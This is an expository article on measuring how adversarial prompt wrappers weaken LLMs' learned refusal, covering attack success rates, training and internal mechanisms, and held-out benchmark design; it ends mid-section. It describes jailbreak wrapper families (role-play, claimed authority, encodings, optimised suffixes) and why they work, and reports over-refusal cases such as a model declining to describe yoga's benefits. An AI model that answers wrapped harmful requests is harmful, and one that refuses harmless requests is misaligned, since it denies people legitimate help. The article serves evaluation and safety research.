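# Testing learned refusal with adversarial prompt wrappers: attack budgets and the measurement of attack strength

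## Refusal training, prompt wrappers and the basic test

A large language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Companies turn such models into chat assistants with further training, and part of this training teaches the assistant to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime or a weapon. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, users have shared ways to reword a refused request so that the assistant answers it. These wordings are commonly called jailbreaks.

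A *refusal gate* is the learned behaviour by which a model declines some requests and answers others. It need not be a separate part of the model, since the weights that produce ordinary answers also produce refusals. To test the gate, evaluators put requests that the model should refuse inside adversarial wording and count how often it answers. Counting is easy, but it is harder to say what the count measures, which depends partly on how the model learned to refuse.

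### How a model learns to refuse

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of a prompt and a good answer and adjust the model until it gives the good answers a higher probability. For safety they mix in pairs where the prompt asks for something harmful and the good answer is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing needless refusals, gives the quantity to minimise as

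$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],\qquad \mathcal{D}=\mathcal{D}_{\text{general}}\cup\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the target answer, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to each token of that answer. The refusals are in $\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}$, and few are needed. The paper cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues that a model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts when refusal pairs make up about 5% of the mix.

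The next stage is reinforcement learning, and Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe the standard version in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. People rank alternative answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the rankings, and the chat model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. But rankings are a clumsy way to convey a safety policy. In one of the paper's experiments, annotators who ranked answers about self-harm favoured those with a US hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

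Their alternative, built at OpenAI, writes the policy down as rules. A grader model estimates how likely each of a list of plain statements is to be true of an answer (it contains a short apology, it criticises the user, it complies), and a weighted sum of these features goes on top of the ordinary reward:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $c$ the answer, $\phi_i$ a feature and $w_i$ its weight. Depending on the request, the rules favour a brief hard refusal, a gentler soft refusal, or compliance. Compliance is on the list because of *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, and Mu and colleagues put harmless requests from near the boundary into the training prompts to hold it down. Some prominent chat models of 2023 balked at innocent questions over a single word such as "kill", as *Reinforcement Learning from Human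 Feedback* (2025) recounts.

OpenAI later moved away from training models simply to comply or refuse. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the company trained o3 to do one or the other, depending on the intent that the prompt seemed to show. It trained GPT-5 with a reward $r = h \cdot s$, the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1. Severely unsafe content gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal gets little because its helpfulness score is low, so the highest-scoring response to a forbidden request is a refusal that also offers something safe and helpful. A tester who sends such a model a risky question may therefore get a harmless partial answer, which doesn't fit a scheme with only "refused" and "complied" as categories.

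A later stage of training can undo some of the refusal learned in an earlier one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of OLMo 3, an open family of models. On a benchmark of unsafe requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and fine-tuning on examples reduced this to 3.0% in the main chat version. Preference training then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 3.9%, still above the rate after fine-tuning.

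All of these methods raise the probability of some answers and lower that of others. None of them installs a rule of the form "if the request is harmful, refuse", so a model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much responses vary without a wrapper. He sent 876 unaltered harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how far sampling strays from the most likely token). A grader model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label.

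Some of that variation is between refusals and hedged half-answers; counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some comes from the grader, which occasionally labeled identical texts differently. Responses to requests for copyrighted material also varied far more than the rest. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, on the model that Larsen studied most closely, a single response matched the majority verdict of all 20 only 92.5% of the time, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the model would refuse again.

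### One test, from request to verdict

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model will help with petty vandalism. A plainly worded request for that help is the *base request*. Sent to the model unchanged, it is the *bare prompt*, which serves as the control condition. A *wrapper* puts the base request inside other text or another format, such as a role-play or an unusual encoding, without changing what it asks for. This can weaken refusal. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) used the same construction in *Jailbroken*, an early systematic study. They started from a prompt $P$ that the model should refuse, submitted a modified prompt $P'$, and checked whether the response to $P'$ was on topic for $P$.

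Both the request and the wrapper need some independence from how the model was trained and how the attack was developed. A *held-out* item played no part in training the gate or in designing or selecting the wrappers. Studies often meet only one of these conditions. Wei and colleagues kept 317 requests out of the design of their attacks and did not look at them until they had collected their data, but as outsiders they could not inspect what OpenAI and Anthropic had trained on. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained their own models, so they could search the training data and drop every test prompt that overlapped with it.

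The tester sends the bare prompt, then the wrapped prompt, and records each response. Each response the model generates is one *target call*. A *judge*, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another model, decides whether each response counts as a failure of refusal. The judge has to compare the response with the base request, not the wrapper's text. If a role-play prompt produces a story that contains no help for a vandal, the attack has failed. Wei and colleagues used a third label, "unclear", for responses that were off topic or showed that the model had not understood.

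The tester must also fix the *attack budget* in advance. This is the limit on what a wrapper may contain and on the resources the attacker may use. The simplest budget allows one wrapper and one target call per request. It also rules out *adaptive attacks*, in which the attacker redesigns the wrapper in response to the particular defence or the target's answers.

Repeat this over $n$ base requests $P_1,\dots,P_n$. Write $L$ for the model, $\tau$ for the wrapper and $J$ for the judge, which returns 1 for a success of the attack and 0 otherwise. The single-attempt *attack success rate* (ASR) is the average verdict:

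$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big)$$

The notation follows Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. When $\tau$ leaves the prompt unchanged, the formula gives the failure rate on bare prompts. With 200 requests, 8 successes on bare prompts and 62 on wrapped ones give rates of 4% and 31%.

The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because the denominator counts the attacker's goals (the base requests), not attacks. This makes no difference with one attempt per request, but it makes a large difference when the budget allows $B$ target calls per request and the tester reports ASR@B, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds within those $B$ calls.

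Because responses are sampled, each base request has its own *per-attempt success probability* under a given wrapper, and single-attempt ASR estimates the average of these probabilities. The 31% above could mean that about a third of the requests break every time and the rest never do, or that every request breaks about one time in three. We cannot tell these cases apart from one verdict per request, but the difference matters to an attacker who can retry, because retrying helps only in the second case.

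### What the number is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft compare ASR to a survival rate in a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. Those figures are indisputable as a description of the patients in the trial. But concluding that the new treatment is better means generalizing to patients outside the trial and assuming that three-year survival is the right measure. People who say "model A is safer than model B, because its ASR is lower" likewise generalize beyond what was tested and assume that ASR is the right measure, usually without stating either step.

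So they ask testers to write down the quantity they are after before estimating it. A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do, and theirs has three parts, $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$. The success criterion $s$ defines which responses truly count as undesirable, as an ideal adjudicator would apply it. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of harmful requests that the test is about. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information. For a single attempt with a given wrapper, the quantity of interest (statisticians call it the estimand) is then

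$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s\big(L(\tau(P));P\big)=1\big]$$

the probability that a request from that population, inside that wrapper, draws a response that really is a failure.

ASR differs from $\alpha$ because it uses a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and the judge $J$ in place of $s$. A longer list reduces the random error, and a confidence interval shows how much remains. Neither corrects for a list full of harmless requests or a judge that errs systematically. The judge's errors can outweigh all the others. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored the same type of attack at 96.0% with keyword matching and at 2.7% with a model as judge. The criterion can also be bad. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine one that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". The resulting ASR would be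 useless even if the judge applied this criterion perfectly and the ASR was accurate.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) specifies all three parts. MLCommons is an industry and academic consortium that runs AI benchmarks. An attack succeeds if the model's response violates a written assessment standard. The requests are 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard. The attacker sends a single text message, controls nothing else, and cannot see the model's weights or its system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions.

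These conditions also distinguish jailbreaks from two related problems, prompt injection and attacks on the weights. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the model's own safeguards, while prompt injection exploits the model's failure to tell its operator's instructions from other text it receives, such as a web page. Attacks on the weights need a different test because they change the model itself, for example by fine-tuning the refusals away, which attacks through the prompt do not.

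### Attack strength, model weakness and lost refusal

The strength of the attack, the weakness of the model and the amount of refusal the wrapper removed can vary separately, but people read a single ASR figure as a measure of all three.

A wrapper's ASR depends on which requests it contains and which model receives them. Chang and colleagues could partly separate these effects because 1,212 of their test prompts each combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 wrapper templates. They drew 20 responses to every prompt from each of 150 small models, and for each model they estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse. When they compared models that differed in the random seed of their initial training (pretraining), both models had the same strongest template in only 27% of pairs. When only the safety training seed differed, the figure was 67%. Which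 wrapper is strongest evidently depends on the model, though these models had a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the exact percentages may not carry over to large ones. Many attacks also have adjustable settings, such as the number of conversation rounds, and Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that one figure at one setting cannot characterise an attack.

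A model's weakness is closer to an average over many wrappers and requests, and it can change even when the ranking of wrappers stays much the same. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the choice of pretraining data had little effect on which prompts broke a model but accounted for about half of the variation in how often models broke, with a wide uncertainty range (12% to 70%).

*Loss of refusal* is the fall in the refusal rate from bare to wrapped prompts on the same base requests. This is the degradation that a wrapper test sets out to measure, and ASR alone does not contain it. Imagine two models that both fail on 30% of wrapped prompts. One fails on 2% of the bare prompts and the other on 28%. If every response that is not a failure is a refusal, the wrapper cost the first model 28 points and the second only 2. The second model has a problem, but the wrapper did not cause it.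 (The held-out set of Wei and colleagues sidesteps the issue, because they kept only requests that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had both declined to answer. For those two models the bare refusal rate starts near 100%.)

Maple and colleagues build the MLCommons benchmark around such a paired comparison. Across eight open-weight systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on bare prompts to 18.65% under attack, a difference of 7.57 percentage points. This is close to a measure of lost refusals but not identical, because the benchmark counts any response that does not violate the standard as safe, whether or not the model refused. Three of the five larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. These systems may be robust, but they may also have misunderstood the transformed prompts, been misjudged, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. A model that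 refuses anything resembling a jailbreak would also refuse a harmless question in the same wrapper, so a low ASR would be little evidence that it had recognised the harmful request inside.

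## Why wrapping a request can weaken refusal

When a model refuses a bare prompt but answers the wrapped version, the wrapper may have kept it from detecting that the request is harmful, or the model may have detected the harm and answered anyway. A judge who sees only the response gives the same verdict in both cases. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes the shared symptom as inconsistency, meaning that the model behaves well on a clean prompt and badly once irrelevant cues surround it. Some researchers have tried to explain this inconsistency by looking at how developers train models, and others by measuring what happens inside the models.

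### Two gaps in safety training

Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Usually these aims agree. Wei and colleagues use the name *competing objectives* for the case where a prompt sets them against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction that is harmless in itself, or writing something very improbable as a continuation of the text so far. They argue that a bigger model would not fix this, because the conflict is in the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 inherited, that quantity was roughly

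$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, which covers helpfulness as well as refusal, and $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage. The second term penalises drift from $\pi_0$, and the third favours a trained model that still predicts ordinary text well. Training therefore favours a refusal only when the reward it adds exceeds any loss on the other two terms.

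*Mismatched generalisation* can weaken refusal even without a conflict between the model's objectives. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form that no refusal example used, and answer it as it would any other question.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues ran 30 conditions on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 requests drawn from the developers' own safety evaluations. One condition, the control, left each request unchanged. They set the temperature to 0 and labelled every response by hand. On the unchanged requests, GPT-4 failed 3% of the time and Claude v1.3 never did, so nearly all of the failures in the other conditions were due to the wrappers. On 317 held-out requests, the most effective combinations later drew on-topic answers 93% of the time from GPT-4 and 89% of the time from Claude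 v1.3. Both models date from the spring of 2023, so these rates can't be used to estimate the rates for current models.

The comparisons between conditions have held up better. GPT-4 failed on 25% of requests when the wrapper set rules for the wording of the response. When the researchers reversed the rules and left the rest of the wrapper alone, it failed on none. This fits the competing objectives explanation, which predicts that instructions clashing with a refusal cause the failures, and that a wrapper of the same length and shape without the clash should have little effect.

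For mismatched generalisation, the telling comparison is between a weaker and a stronger model. A wrapper in an unfamiliar encoding should be harmless to a model that cannot read it and harmful to one that can read it but never saw it in refusal training. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on 3% of encoded requests, and 91% of its responses were "unclear", mostly because it had not understood. GPT-4 could read the encoding and failed on 34%. But that wrapper asked for encoded output too. With only the input encoded, GPT-4's failures fell to 9%, which is hard to explain if the strangeness of the input did all the work. (With 32 requests, 9% is three of them.)

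Wei and colleagues did not have the developers' training data, so they could confirm their ideas only indirectly. To test mismatched generalisation properly, researchers would have to know what refusal training covered and vary that coverage. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a partial attempt, in which safety tuning on some categories of prompt left the model more vulnerable on most of the categories left out of the tuning.

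Competing objectives are easier to study in open models. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a question with its four options, with or without an instruction to reply with a single letter. They used the probability that the response opens with "I" as a proxy for refusal, since "I" began 99.5% of this model's refusals and 1.7% of its other responses. On 154 questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form, this probability was about 0.5 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. With a sentence that only introduced the question as multiple choice, it was between 0.34 and 0.52. Qwen3-8B behaved the same way. The instruction is not quite a wrapper, because picking a letter reveals less than writing out an answer, but the question and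 options stayed the same throughout the comparison.

The researchers also looked for the conflict inside the model by switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. If choosing a letter crowds out refusal, switching off these heads should bring refusal back. In Llama it did, slightly. The stand-in for refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. In Qwen, refusal did not return. The instruction clearly affects behaviour in both models, but the proposed mechanism has modest support, and only in Llama. *SpecCloak* (2026) summarises related work by Deng and colleagues as finding competition between attention heads that favour continuing the text and heads tied to safety.

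### What the wrapper changes

Evaluators need a way to sort wrappers that does not depend on which explanation is right. The simplest way is to sort them by what they change about the prompt. The last column below gives the failure mode researchers usually cite, but it is only a rough guide.

| What changes | Description | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Role or fiction | The prompt asks the model to respond as a character or inside a story. | Competing objectives |
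| Claimed authority | The prompt presents the request as legitimate because of who is asking or why. | Competing objectives |
| Output format | The prompt constrains the structure, style or wording of the response. | Both |
| Encoding or language | The request appears in a cipher, an altered spelling or another language that the model can still interpret. | Mismatched generalisation |
| Added context | Other material surrounds the request, such as unrelated tasks, a long earlier conversation or a machine-generated string. | Both |

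*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes the last two rows: obfuscation transforms the surface of the request, while long-context wrappers leave its phrasing unchanged and work through the text before it. Machine-generated strings don't fit neatly into any row. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both failure modes from 2023 and adds groups for adversarial robustness and mixed attacks.

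Many real wrappers involve both failure modes. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) assigns one stylistic wrapper to each mode but acknowledges that both probably operate at once. This overlap makes wrappers harder to classify and experiments harder to interpret. For example, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that the combination lies further from the model's training data. But combining techniques also adds more instructions that compete with refusal, so a successful attack would not show which explanation was correct.

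### Refusal in the first few tokens

A more specific account is that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models, which had no safety training. On 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. The Llama base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of them, but when its response began with a supplied refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Even a model that was never taught to refuse will mostly continue a refusal once it has begun, because refusals in ordinary text usually continue that way.

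Training can therefore get most of the visible benefit by changing the opening alone. Write $h$ for a harmful response to the prompt $x$, and $h_1$ for its first token. Then

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero even when the second factor has not changed. Qi and colleagues found that the chat models' predictions diverged from the base models' predictions much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later tokens, a pattern they call *shallow* alignment.

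On this account, a wrapper weakens refusal when it changes how the response begins. Fictional frames and format constraints often do that, as does a request for encoded output, which would help explain why encoding only the input had so little effect in 2023. The account also implies that wrappers should weaken refusal less in a model trained to refuse partway through a response. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests, with some training responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The success rate of machine-optimised suffixes (strings added after the request) fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another.

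That supports the account, with reservations. Half of the extra refusal training used ordinary refusals from the first token, so part of the gain may come from more training of the usual kind. The suffixes still worked on nearly a fifth of requests. The experiment also did not include role-play, claimed authority or the other natural-language wrappers, so it did not test the prediction for most rows of the table.

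The developer's training method also affects how shallow a model's refusal is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training scheme with standard preference training in three models, measuring how strongly each scheme suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. The staged scheme suppressed them about three times as much in total, and still 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. Models trained with it also better resisted attacks that tamper with the opening of a response. A tester therefore cannot assume that a new model's refusal is shallow.

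### A direction for refusal

As a transformer processes a prompt, it represents each token at each layer by a long list of numbers, the token's *activations*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in these numbers in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

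$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{H}}\mathbf{x}(t) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{N}}\mathbf{x}(t)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{N}$ are the harmful and harmless sets, and $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the vector of activations for instruction $t$ at a chosen layer and token position. They repeated this over many layers and positions and kept the vector that best controlled refusal. Removing the component of the activations along this vector largely stopped the models from refusing. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might be dangerous.

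If refusal depends on one direction in the model's activations, a wrapper should weaken refusal to the extent that it lowers activation along that direction, and its class should not matter otherwise. Arditi and colleagues tested this with a machine-optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions three times each: unedited, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of equal length. Activation along the direction stayed high with the random suffix but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the optimised one. The optimised suffix also drew attention away from the instruction and onto itself in the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction. The experiment is well controlled, but it covers only one suffix and the smallest of the paper's 13 models, and they don't claim more for it than that.

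The letter instruction is a second case. Epifantsev and colleagues compared matched questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions and 0.035 to 0.038 for multiple-choice questions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the similarity was also lower for multiple-choice questions, but the difference was small and noisy.

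Later work disputes that a single direction mediates refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each mediate it, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions differed, and refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled admissions that the model lacks some ability. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which the paper attributes to a shared core with category-specific additions. The practical result of 2024 still holds, but it is doubtful that activation along one vector will predict how much refusal a wrapper removes in every category of request.

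### Recognising a request and answering it anyway

Arditi and colleagues warned that their vector might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two sets cannot show which the vector represents.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying the mistakes of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, which were harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for an answered harmful request mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, they resembled those for other requests that the model answers. The activations therefore reflect harmfulness before they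 reflect the decision to refuse.

They then checked that the two signals do different things. They added a question to harmless instructions that asked whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction switched the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is the correct answer for a harmless instruction but also sounds like a refusal.

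This gives "recognition" a measurable meaning. For activations $h^\ell$ at the end of the instruction in layer $\ell$ of $L$, the harmfulness score is

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^\ell,\mu^\ell_{\text{harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h^\ell,\mu^\ell_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

where each $\mu^\ell$ is the average over known examples. A positive score means that the activations lie closer to those of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues computed it for wrapped prompts that had already succeeded against each model. The table gives the percentage with a positive score, meaning prompts that the model recognised by this measure and answered all the same.

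| Model | Optimised suffix | Persuasive rewording | Prompt template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, some wrappers should stop it from recognizing harm, and others should stop that recognition from leading to refusal. The two Llama models show this split fairly clearly, with persuasion often removing the harmfulness signal and suffixes and templates leaving it in place. In Qwen2, however, templates removed the signal in nearly half of the successful cases, more often than persuasion did. The class of a wrapper therefore does not determine which of the two failures occurs. The cut-off at zero is also a convention, and Zhao and colleagues note that the best threshold may lie elsewhere.

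*HARC* (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals for three other wrappers. A role-play template lowered refusal and left harmfulness intact. Recasting the request as code lowered both. Prompts rewritten by an attacking model lowered harmfulness but raised refusal, and the model still complied, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which the refusal signal alone determines whether a model refuses. According to the paper, both signals came back strongly in the role-play and rewritten cases while the model was writing its response, but too late for it to change course. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found something similar by inserting, partway through a harmful response, the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The activations at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text better as the response went on. This qualifies the first-tokens account, because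 although refusal may be shallow in such models, the information needed to refuse is still present and increasing well after the opening.

Role-play has been studied most closely since then. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) kept the request the same, varied the parts of the role-play around it, and found internal states where intervening changes whether the model refuses. According to *SpecCloak*, Chowdhury and colleagues showed that role-play weakens the step from recognising harm to refusing. This fits the template results for the Llama models and the role-play result in *HARC*, but not the Qwen2 figure.

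Wrapping a request can also make a model more likely to refuse, as it did with Claude v1.3. None of the role-play wrappers that Wei and colleagues tried on it succeeded, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It also refused a harmless control request under the same wrappers, so it was reacting to the wrapper regardless of the request inside.

Without access to activations, a tester has only indirect signs of whether a model recognized a request as harmful, such as the text of its reasoning. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* cites work by Qin and colleagues (2026) in which models complied with harmful requests even though their reasoning acknowledged the risk, a clear case of recognition without refusal. Reasoning that mentions no risk is much weaker evidence that the model failed to recognize it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing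 Rewards* (2026) concludes that in current open models with safety training, the reasoning often serves as a "rubber stamp" for the final decision, so it may omit information present in the activations.

Most of these internal measurements come from open models of around 8 billion parameters whose developers trained them to refuse outright. Safe-completion training, OpenAI's method for GPT-5, may produce different internal representations, and we cannot tell from the older results whether a model trained this way has a comparable refusal direction. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that would be suitable for testing this, with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training but different types of safety training.

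## Choosing held-out requests, wrappers and controls

A wrapper test needs base requests, wrappers and control prompts for comparison. A poor choice of any of these can make weak learned refusal look strong. A model that has learned to refuse certain phrases or a certain template will pass a test built from the same phrases or template, even if it doesn't recognise harm in any other prompt.

### Three levels of holding out

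*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) notes that users can usually put a different base request into the same wrapper. A tester can therefore hold out the requests, the wrappers or both.

Suppose a developer has trained a model against a popular role-play template. Putting new requests into that template shows whether the resistance extends beyond the requests used in training. It gives little evidence about other wrappers, because the model may have learned only to recognize the template.

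Putting known requests into new wrappers tests whether the model still refuses a familiar request when its form changes. The model can pass this test by matching familiar words, which works well when the wrapper only adds text around the request but fails when the wrapper encodes or translates it.

People usually want to make the broader claim that the model would refuse an unfamiliar harmful request in an unfamiliar wrapper. Testing that claim requires new requests in new *families* of wrapper. If role-play is the held-out family, for example, the tester has to keep every role-play out of training, because even a newly written one would be familiar to a model trained on others. Even then, good results on one held-out family are weak evidence that the model will do well on another.

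Published results often mix these levels. Irpan and colleagues built their training data from the harmful requests in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). They tested on requests from two other sets, in a mixture of seen and unseen wrappers. One of their methods cut the ASR of Gemini 2.5 Flash on one of those sets from 67.8% to 2.9%. This is good evidence that the training carried over to other requests, but the pooled figure doesn't show how much of the improvement holds for the unseen wrappers.

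A test that shares sources with a system's training data can overstate the system's performance, and the clearest evidence of how much comes from classifiers that flag malicious prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained such classifiers on model activations, using 18 datasets. The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. On new examples from the training datasets, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.997. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the pooled score was 0.912. For one dataset, accuracy differed by 25 points between the two kinds of test.

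The probable cause is that each dataset has a recognisable style. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing the dataset often revealed whether a prompt was malicious. These classifiers are not refusal gates, and the gap may be a different size for refusal gates. But a model trained to refuse one benchmark's requests could learn that benchmark's style in the same way, which is a good reason to split data by source instead of at random. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), another paper on detecting jailbreaks, uses both kinds of split. In the split by source, five of its nine sources appear only in the test set.

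### Near-duplicates and public benchmarks

Splitting by source fails when the sources share requests, as the public request sets do. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) took 18% of its harmful requests from AdvBench, a 2023 list of 520 requests, and 27% from HarmBench and an earlier competition dataset. A developer who trains on HarmBench and tests on JailbreakBench may therefore have trained on up to about a quarter of the test requests. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defence, merges JailbreakBench's 100 requests with AdvBench's 520 for a reported total of 620, so it evidently did not remove the overlap.

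Single sets contain near-duplicates too. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, counted 24 bomb-related requests in AdvBench. If a developer splits AdvBench at random into training and test halves, some of the 24 will almost certainly land in each half, and the model will have been trained on a topic that was meant to be held out.

HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning on the test behaviours or on any that are semantically identical to them. Checking for exact matches can't enforce this rule. The contamination check in *HARC* found that one of its training sets shared topics with the attack benchmarks, but no exact prompts. A safer method is to group requests by what they ask for and put each whole group on one side of the split. At a minimum, testers can remove near-identical requests before sampling,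 as *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) did when it combined HarmBench and AdvBench prompts to compare refusal in English and Somali.

Collections of wrapped prompts can contain an even worse form of duplication. According to *Beyond AUROC* (2026), the 850 prompts released for one suffix attack all contain essentially the same request with different suffixes. A result on those prompts covers many suffixes but only one request, even if its confidence interval is narrow. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 distinct requests and also tested those requests without the suffix.

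Public benchmarks also enter training data directly. Irpan and colleagues openly trained on HarmBench, but commercial developers seldom disclose what they train on. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an evaluator who runs the same benchmark on two versions of a system, unaware that the developers added the benchmark to the training data in between. The two scores then measure different things, even though the procedure is the same. An outside tester can write a private set of similar requests and compare refusal rates. If the model refuses the public requests much more reliably than the private ones, it may well have been trained on the public ones.

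### Selecting wrappers on one set and scoring them on another

Testers usually try several wrappers and report the best one. If they choose it and score it on the same requests, the score is too high.

Take 20 wrappers that each have a true success rate of 10%, and try every one on 50 requests. Each wrapper should succeed about 5 times, but chance will give some of them 3 and others 8. If the errors are independent, the number of successes $X_j$ for wrapper $j$ follows a binomial distribution, and the expected best score is

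$$\frac{1}{50}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le 20} X_j\Big] = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=0}^{49}\big(1-F(k)^{20}\big) \approx \frac{9.3}{50}$$

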